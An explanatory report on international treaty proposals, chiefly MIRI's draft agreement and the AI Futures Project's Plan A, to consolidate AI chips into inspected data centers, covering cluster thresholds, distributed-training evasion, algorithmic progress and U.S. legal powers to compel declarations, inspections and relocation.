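# Consolidating AI chips into monitored facilities and verifying their destruction

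## What the treaty proposals would require of AI chips

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would require states to declare the specialized chips that developers use to build large AI models, keep them in data centers that foreign inspectors can enter, and destroy them only under international oversight. Bringing chips under inspection in this way is usually called consolidation, whether they are monitored where they are or moved elsewhere. No such agreement is in force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people, published the fullest draft in November 2025. Another plan, AI 2040: Plan A, followed in July 2026 and would treat the chips quite differently.

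### Chips, data centers and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. A data center houses such chips, sometimes more than a hundred thousand of them, and supplies their electricity, cooling and network links. Engineers train a model by running data through it while the chips adjust its billions of internal numbers. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The same chips do both jobs, so an inspector cannot tell which one they are doing just by finding and counting them.

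One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Treaty drafters count chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) and two years to complete one of 10^24. This estimate comes from the MIRI text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take sixteen chips 2,000 years, or 100,000 chips about four months, so a run of that size needs thousands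 of chips working together.

Hardware on that scale is also hard to hide, unlike an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement proposals. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can measure computing power through operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies own much of it.

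### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they call their numerical limits best guesses.

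The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. An Executive Council governs the coalition. It initially has only those two members and makes new decisions only when both agree. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body collects declarations, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules. Its Director-General can change a limit immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

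States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report the code, data and expected size beforehand, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that predate the agreement. The 10^24 limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

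The chip rules are meant to make those limits enforceable. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a facility that the state has declared to the technical body. States have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do.

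Inspectors would then have continuing physical access, so they could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the operator described them honestly. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stay off. New chips would enter the system at the factory, and the Council could cap yearly production. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because a better algorithm would let fewer chips do the same work.

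### The companion draft

MIRI's agreement is easy to confuse with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the book's website. The two documents have nearly identical articles on chips, including the 120 days and the destruction certificates, but their institutions differ.

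The companion draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, modeled on existing treaty bodies, instead of a council of two. Every member state has one vote in the agency's conference. A 15-seat executive council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, decides most questions by majority.

If one state suspects another of hiding chips, both drafts allow challenge inspections, which are inspections of the suspected site at short notice. In the companion draft, a majority of the council can send the inspectors. The MIRI agreement requires the Council to be unanimous, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. To reassure these two leading powers, Scher and colleagues instead rely on each running its own verification effort alongside the technical body, which must share everything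 it learns with both.

The MIRI agreement is stricter than the If Anyone Builds It draft on day-to-day matters. Under the draft, a medium-sized training run may go ahead if the agency has not responded after 30 days, and an owner may move chips on 14 days' notice if the agency has the chance to watch. The MIRI agreement also requires 14 days' notice, but the technical body must approve the move, and a lack of response never counts as permission to train.

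### Where destruction comes in

Neither draft requires states to destroy all their excess chips. The main provision on destruction is the last paragraph of Article V. It counts a chip that is broken or no longer needed as a working chip until the technical body has coordinated certification of its destruction. Anyone destroying chips must do so under oversight, follow an approved method and finish with a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without express permission. The approved methods belong in an annex that Scher and colleagues did not write.

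Article V mentions "surplus" chips, but the treaty does not define "surplus" or set a deadline for disposing of these chips. An owner with more chips than the permitted uses require could keep the extra ones in a monitored facility indefinitely, switched off if necessary.

Destruction is compulsory, or nearly so, only when a state withdraws. Article XV requires a withdrawing state either to send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody approved by the Council, or to make them permanently inoperable. States can also lose hardware through enforcement. If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require the offender to give up hardware. Article XII authorizes other states, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence. Such an attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased,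 once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant assets, or once the attacking state itself decides that the threat has passed.

Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter agreement, under which the world would decommission its existing chips and the factories that make them. They think a state that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to stop it. If the chips remain, breakout (leaving the limits and reaching a prohibited capability before others can respond) could be quick. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI models, and because they judged that a less strict agreement would be easier to reach, but they acknowledge that this may be the wrong balance.

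### Plan A

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site, under the deal all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately enters "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction".

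For chips that already exist, the plan resembles MIRI's. *Introducing Plan A*, a supportive blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes how the two governments would trace chips through the customer records of Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects this to find 98.5 percent of them. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", open to the other side's auditors.

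The proposals differ on chips made later. MIRI's Council could limit production. Under Plan A, the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040, while governments hold back software progress. That much computing power would be very dangerous if the deal collapsed, so each power places its new chips where its rival can reach them.

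*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique from the research group Forethought, describes how the plan would work. The United States would build nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would build in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country detected a violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centers. According to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the sites are abroad so that a rival could destroy them without bloodshed and without starting a world war. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", equal to what it owned before the deal and out of the rival's reach, so mutual destruction would leave both with roughly what they had at the start.

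The name recalls mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers, and Forethought thinks the comparison weakens the case for the plan. A nuclear state refrains from attacking because the other side would retaliate. By the same logic, China would leave American data centers alone even after an American violation, because it would lose its own in return, but the plan needs China to destroy them. By 2040 the plan gives China a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States but only a tenth as much in cold storage, so China would also lose most of its relative position by carrying out the threat. Forethought estimates that if the deal failed in 2033, the larger stock of chips would make a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI about 25 times faster than in 2030, so a few days' hesitation could be too long.

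Nobody has tested the threat that these objections concern, and a government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens might well carry it out. But the plan leaves much open about who decides. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan has plenty of detail on making chips visible and on the stalemate but no decision procedures.

Scher and colleagues list the same devices in their notes on withdrawal: mutual kill switches, chips that need licenses from several states to keep running, and data centers in third countries. They left all of these out of the treaty's withdrawal terms and kept to what they call minimal deterrence. However, the treaty's technical body could still call for chips that the Council can switch off remotely.

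### Proposals that do not gather the chips

Most proposals would control chips without consolidating them. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals and found consolidation in one, the MIRI agreement. Four of the eight are studies of verification methods and set no limits of their own. The other three, all from 2025, also set limits: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table gives the thresholds from Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, with speeds converted into approximate H100-equivalents.

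| Proposal | Training banned above | Licensing or monitoring of chips starts at | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | no limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |

Aguirre would require developers to prove cryptographically what they trained. The proposal also includes licenses, a register of chip locations, limits on the links between chips, and remote kill switches, but the survey lists no on-site inspectors for it. *A Narrow Path* includes inspectors, licensing, kill switches, identity checks on cloud companies' customers, and satellite surveillance. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine inspectors and cameras with export controls, caps on chip production, and firmware that stops a chip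 from working without a valid license.

The proposals disagree about very large clusters, as the last column of the table shows. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre treat them as dangerous in themselves and forbid them. The MIRI agreement allows clusters of any size, and its technical body may tell a state to merge its sites into fewer, larger ones, on the theory that a big cluster under constant monitoring is safer than many small ones that inspectors cannot all visit.

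MIRI is probably less isolated than the count of one in eight suggests. The MIRI agreement and *A Narrow Path* would treat a large data center that stays in place and admits inspectors in much the same way. They differ mainly over small clusters, which only MIRI would make their owners move. Plan A, which was not among the eight, also relocates chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime that they think would be sufficient and base it on MIRI's consolidation, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point if every other method fails.

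### Why gather them at all

Scher and colleagues see consolidation as the only feasible option short of destroying the world's existing stock of AI chips, because current chips are not secure enough to monitor from a distance. Methods for making chips report their own activity are at an early stage, and owners could refuse to install the software on chips in unknown locations. Inspectors therefore have to be physically present, and they can cover only a limited number of sites.

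Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning would no longer apply if manufacturers built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips themselves, because owners could then keep their chips wherever they liked. Their estimates of how long this would take come from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Weaker mechanisms might be ready within months. Mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, one that would cheat in secret but fears being caught, would take two to five years to develop. The technology would then have to reach the chips in use. Aarne and colleagues thought it might take four years to replace old chips with new, secure ones. Scher and colleagues hope that technicians could retrofit existing chips in one or two years, for a total of three to seven years. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the report,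 so they did not shorten the estimate.

Other researchers expect results sooner from monitoring network cables without modifying the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that record the traffic in a data center. The operator commits to a record of the work in advance, and examiners check random samples of it on computers with no outside connection. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a shared data center that both sides have checked. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring in Plan A would take one to two years, and the *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summary estimates that the initial hardware would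 cost single-digit billions of dollars.

Consolidation would still be needed under these shorter estimates, because someone has to install the taps in a known building and then guard them. Only monitoring inside the chip could make consolidation unnecessary, and governments would still have to find the chips already in use. The hoped-for retrofit in one or two years depends on someone already tracking those chips.

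## Deciding which chips must go into monitored facilities

The MIRI agreement defines a covered cluster as any set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Owners can keep smaller sets where they are, without inspectors, as long as they do not combine them with other chips or use them for prohibited training.

### The tests in the definition

The speed limit is 15,824 trillion FLOP per second, or 16 times the H100's speed at 16-bit precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a seller could quote either figure. The agreement therefore also expresses the limit as "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by how many bits each number has, so an H100 gets the same score at either precision.

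The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the amount 16 H100s hold. It counts accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips, where a model has to fit during training. The definition originally had no memory limit. Rahman (2026) recommended one in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and the agreement's text now includes it. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, was worried about chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s stay just under the speed limit but hold 4,000 GB, so they can train a much larger model than 16 H100s can.

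Chips count together as a cluster if they meet any one of three more tests. The first is that they are in the same place, which covers servers that someone could connect in an afternoon. The second is that the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. Scher and colleagues aimed this test at machines in different buildings with a data-center-grade connection between them, and chose the figure because internet connections outside data centers are slower. The third, which has no numerical threshold, is that the chips' owner has networked them to work on the same job.

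Ownership is not a criterion in any of these tests. If three companies each rent space in the same building for one eight-chip H100 server, the three servers together appear to count as a covered cluster, although no company's server would on its own.

### Which machines cross the line today

Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, and adding a third in the same building exceeds it. For other chips, the number needed to go over depends on which limit they reach first. The table gives the smallest number of chips that exceeds each limit, calculated from the specifications Rahman lists.

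| Chip | Exceeds the speed limit at | Exceeds the memory limit at |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 51 chips | 17 chips |
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 17 | 9 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 8 | 7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 27 | 11 |
| Google TPU v6e | 18 | 41 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72, and one rack has the computing power of about 164 H100s. An eight-chip server built with the B200, the processor in those racks, performs 18,000 trillion FLOP per second and holds 1,536 GB of memory, so it appears to be a covered cluster by itself. Rahman expected the memory limit to be a light burden because common eight-chip servers hold only 640 GB, which is true of A100 and H100 servers but not of B200 servers.

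The price of enough chips to cross the threshold has also changed. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and were reassured that few individuals own that many. Rahman gives prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $7,000 for an A100, plus about 64 percent for the rest of the server. At those prices, 16 H100s in servers cost about $656,000, but 17 A100s, which the memory limit now covers, cost about $200,000. New AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a November 2026 listing from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. An eight-chip B200 server therefore costs at least a few hundred thousand dollars. Buyers at these prices include university laboratories and small companies as well as AI developers.

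### Why sixteen

The number comes from the limits on training. The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips, their speed and their utilization, which is the share of top speed that they reach in practice. At 8-bit precision an H100's top speed is about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen of them at 50 percent utilization perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

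A run of 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for reporting and monitoring, then takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban, takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Both times would double with 16-bit numbers. Developers could not get around the ban by switching to 8-bit numbers, because the agreement counts the higher of the actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent.

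So an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could easily do a run that developers are supposed to report, and could do a banned one only if its owner waited two years. Whether anyone would wait that long depends on how fast the field is moving, because a long run can lose to a later one that starts with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

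T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, T is about four and a half months. Progress would be slower under the agreement, and Rahman, after corresponding with its authors, assumed yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent. T is then 740 days, almost exactly the two years that 16 H100s need. By slowing AI progress, the treaty would also make slow training more worthwhile, and on these figures the limit of 16 leaves no margin.

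Scher and colleagues also wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident. They did not want to set it lower than necessary because they thought clusters of fewer than about 100 chips would be quite difficult to find.

The threshold does little to limit the use of finished models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about 1,000 GB, which fits within the memory limit. The agreement permits this on the assumption that today's models are safe enough to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett argues, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

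### Borderline hardware

The agreement defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, but other hardware may also count if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they leave the precise wording to an annex that nobody has written.

Gaming cards are the most likely source of disputes. It would take 54 cards with 24 GB each to exceed the memory limit, so a household won't exceed it, but a film studio's rendering farm might. Rahman expects such farms to be exempt. Their cards use a cheaper kind of memory than the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and Rahman's version of the limit counted only high-bandwidth memory. But the agreement refers to "accelerator memory", which on a plain reading includes both.

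Ordinary server processors are much slower at AI work than an H100 and aren't designed mainly for it. But Scher and colleagues also write that monitoring should apply to any chips above the limit that an owner could configure to train or run AI, and a cloud company's largest halls of ordinary servers might qualify. They probably did not intend this, since the agreement lets members trade non-AI chips freely among themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general processors from their survey, and leave open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

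The computer in a self-driving car does AI work all day, and Scher and colleagues name self-driving cars among the uses they want to protect. One car's computer is far below the limit, but a carmaker's parking lot can hold many of them. If each had a tenth of an H100's speed, 161 parked cars would count as a covered cluster on a literal reading. The annex would presumably exempt chips built into vehicles, but it would also have to deal with people removing those chips.

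Supercomputers are an easier case because the definition lists "every supercomputer" as an example. The operator of a supercomputer used for both weather forecasting and AI would therefore have to admit inspectors. Under the agreement, states should not house AI chips alongside unrelated hardware, since mixed sites are harder to monitor, but Scher and colleagues accept that separating them may not be worth the effort. The technical body could instead restrict the numerical precision at which the chips operate. Many scientific simulations need higher precision than AI training does, so this restriction could leave them mostly unaffected.

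Unconnected chips count as well. A dealer with 17 H100s in a storeroom appears to hold a covered cluster, because the chips are in one place. Below the limit, states would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales and notice new clusters forming. Scher and colleagues considered making owners register every chip at least as powerful as an H100, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have listed the clusters.

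### Small clusters joined over the internet

The definition works best if serious training needs many chips in one place. That was once a safe assumption, because chips normally exchange updates after every training step, which requires links of hundreds of gigabits per second. Newer methods need far less bandwidth. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Developers can also compress the data the sites send. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that these savings can probably be combined, which weakens any rule that tries to prevent training by limiting link speed.

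The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its developers trained it over the internet using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the agreement's ban threshold. It matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, despite training on substantially less data. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed the limits in current laws and treaty drafts by spreading a run over many small sites, though this would cost more than using one data center. The simulator extrapolates from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, so its cost estimates for the largest runs are uncertain. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, did better than it had assumed in several respects.

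Such a network would already break the rules, because sites that work on the same job count as one covered cluster even if their links are too slow for the 25-gigabit test. But the sites are hard to find. Rahman rates bandwidth caps and internet monitoring as poor remedies and prefers chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

The memory limit makes a hidden network larger and easier to notice. Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. If that is not enough, Barnett suggests lowering the size of cluster that owners may keep unmonitored, though this would require more intrusive tracking.

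### A line that may have to fall

Algorithmic progress could also require lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach of unmonitored owners, the limit would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The agreement lets its technical body revise the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 as a possible next step. At a threefold yearly drop, that cut would offset less than eight months of progress.

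The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the computing needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also relies on a 2024 study, gives a similar range of two to six.

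More recent estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold a year for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing between 2023 and 2025. It estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. Unlike the 2024 study, the Epoch AI and MIRI estimates include post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one.

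| Basis | Yearly drop in computing needed | Time for the line to fall from 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman's assumption for software progress under the agreement | 1.5-fold | 6.8 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.2 years |
| MIRI's forecast | 20-fold | 11 months |

All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers often keep secret how much computing they use for training, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and researchers end up fitting trends to a handful of models. Including error bars, the estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

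There is also some reason to think progress would slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measures to the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger. If most of the gain comes from large runs, banning them would also hold back efficiency, and small clusters would benefit least from changes like these. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23.

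Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text that larger models generate. Existing large models would remain available under the agreement, so this source of progress would be hard to stop. Scher and colleagues also warn that average rates of progress hide sudden jumps. By the 2024 study's estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of progress. For these reasons the agreement restricts research as well as chips. Barnett thinks chip controls would eventually stop working if research continued unchecked, for instance once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

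### Is sixteen too low?

When MIRI presented the agreement online, one reader objected that the limit of 16 H100s seemed a bit too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half of their 16-bit speed would need 1,981 years to complete one, much longer than anyone expects the treaty to last. The reader argued that runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the rules should allow anything safely below them. Assuming that algorithms improve tenfold and that a frontier-scale run should take about 50 years, the reader proposed a limit of 64 H100s.

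MIRI replied that its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than the run in the 1,981-year estimate, and that 8-bit training would halve the time. Dividing 1,981 years by 500 and then by two gives about two years, which matches MIRI's own calculation. The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which training run to prevent. With 64 H100s, a run at MIRI's threshold would take six months.

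The reader's allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the objection. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a tenfold improvement takes just over two years, not 50. The gap between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP would close in less than six years at that rate, and in less than three at Epoch AI's tenfold rate. The objection is stronger if the research restrictions work, because the threshold could then stay where it is for much longer and fewer small owners would have to give up their hardware.

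*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set much higher limits than MIRI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, *A Narrow Path* requires licensing from 10^17 FLOP per second and *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18, about 6 and 63 times MIRI's limit. Both proposals regulate training runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban them above 10^27. If their speeds, like MIRI's, refer to 16-bit precision, and training again uses 8-bit precision at half speed, the largest unregulated cluster would take the following times.

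| Proposal | Time to reach a regulated run | Time to reach a banned run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Aguirre | 116 days | 32 years |

Relative to its own ban, MIRI's threshold is the most permissive of the three. The other two proposals can exempt larger clusters because they allow training runs a thousand times larger. If danger starts at 10^24 FLOP, an unlicensed cluster could reach that in 116 days under *A Narrow Path* and in 12 days under Aguirre's rules. The two proposals cap licensed clusters at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. A cluster just below Aguirre's cap could complete a prohibited 10^27 FLOP run in 116 days, so the plan depends on inspecting what licensed clusters do. A cluster just below the cap in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years.

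## The legal power to take or relocate privately owned chips

In the United States, private companies own most of the chips these limits would cover. To carry out a consolidation treaty, the government might need four different legal powers: to make companies declare their chips, to send inspectors into their buildings, to order them to move chips to another site while they keep ownership, and to take or destroy the chips. At present it has a reasonable claim only to the power to require declarations.

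Ratifying a treaty would not provide the other three. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty binds American courts only if it takes direct effect by its own terms or Congress passes a statute to carry it out. Reid v. Covert (1957) established that no treaty can override constitutional rights.

### Declarations

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense, also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second (about 101,000 H100-equivalents), including their location and total computing power. The Commerce Department had proposed the detailed rule but not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews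 them every few years.

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed stronger powers. A bill in the previous Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee "covered integrated circuits" as well as AI models. A 2025 Senate bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to disclose details of their AI systems, but it does not cover chips.

Compelled declarations raise two constitutional problems, both manageable. The Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about hotel registers that a business must have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before a neutral decision-maker. In Haynes v. United States (1968), the Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, but an individual who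 kept 20 chips in a garage after the deadline would, so a statute might need to bar prosecutors from using late declarations as evidence.

### Foreign inspectors on private sites

Congress has already given foreign inspectors access to private American property. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit commercial chemical plants, accompanied by American officials. The government must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which a judge grants on evidence that the plant falls under the Convention and that the inspectors chose it by a neutral method. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

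That second requirement would cause problems for a chip treaty. Suspicion of a hidden cluster might rest on a satellite image or an unexplained electricity bill, and a judge might find either insufficient. The foreign government that requested the inspection might also refuse to reveal its stronger evidence in an American court.

The 1998 Act protects owners in other ways that a chip statute could copy. It exempts the information they report from public disclosure, and it lets them sue the United States for damages if an inspector takes their property or leaks their trade secrets. Leaks would matter at least as much to AI companies, and Scher and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. The Act also bars sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis, and a similar rule could keep network recordings and model data in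 the country. Finally, the Act lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention gives no such right for challenge inspections, and another state could fairly call this a loophole.

The larger difference is how long inspectors stay. The Convention caps most routine visits to commercial plants at between one and four days, and challenge inspections at 84 hours. The MIRI agreement would give inspectors continuing access and let them install cameras and other equipment. A warrant for a single search would not cover that, and the Supreme Court has treated much smaller intrusions as takings of property. In Loretto (1982), it held that New York had to pay a landlord for requiring a cable television box on a building. In Cedar Point (2021), it reached the same conclusion about a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for three hours a day,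 120 days a year.

In Cedar Point, the Court also said that the government may require access in return for a license, as long as the access is related to the risk and proportionate to it. Congress could therefore avoid the problem by making it illegal to operate a covered cluster without a license and requiring licensees to admit inspectors and their equipment.

### When moving or banning chips is a taking

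The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but does not prohibit an otherwise lawful taking. Whether the government would owe chip owners anything depends heavily on how Congress words the order.

Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) is the leading case on movable property. A New Deal program required raisin growers to give part of their crop (47 percent in one year) to a government committee for little or no payment, in order to keep prices up. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them the value of the missing raisins plus a penalty of about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects raisins as fully as it protects land, and that physically appropriating them is a taking even if the growers keep a share in any profits from their sale.

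Courts have treated bans on possession differently. Bump stocks are attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In December 2018 the federal firearms bureau classed them as illegal machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claims in 2021 because Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, so the owners had never had a right to keep the devices. That reasoning would not help a government that wanted to take AI chips, because their owners bought them lawfully. It also no longer holds for bump stocks, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they are not machine guns.

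In 2020, a second appeals court upheld Maryland's own ban on similar devices and gave a more useful reason. Maryland had not required owners to give the devices to the state or to anyone else, so the majority found no appropriation of the kind in Horne, though one judge dissented. Older Supreme Court decisions on destroying or idling property are consistent with this distinction.

| Case | What the government did | Did it owe compensation? |
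|---|---|---|
| Miller v. Schoene (1928) | Ordered owners to cut down cedars that spread a disease to apple orchards | No |
| United States v. Caltex (1952) | Blew up oil depots in Manila before Japanese troops arrived | No |
| United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958) | Closed gold mines during a war to free their workers for other mines | No |

Central Eureka is the closest precedent for chips that stay in place with the power off. The mine owners lost the use of their equipment for almost three years, but the government never occupied the mines. Owners of idle chips could still argue that a rule goes too far under a looser test, in which courts weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the measure. They would have a better case than the miners if the order lasted for decades, because chips lose value much faster than gold ore.

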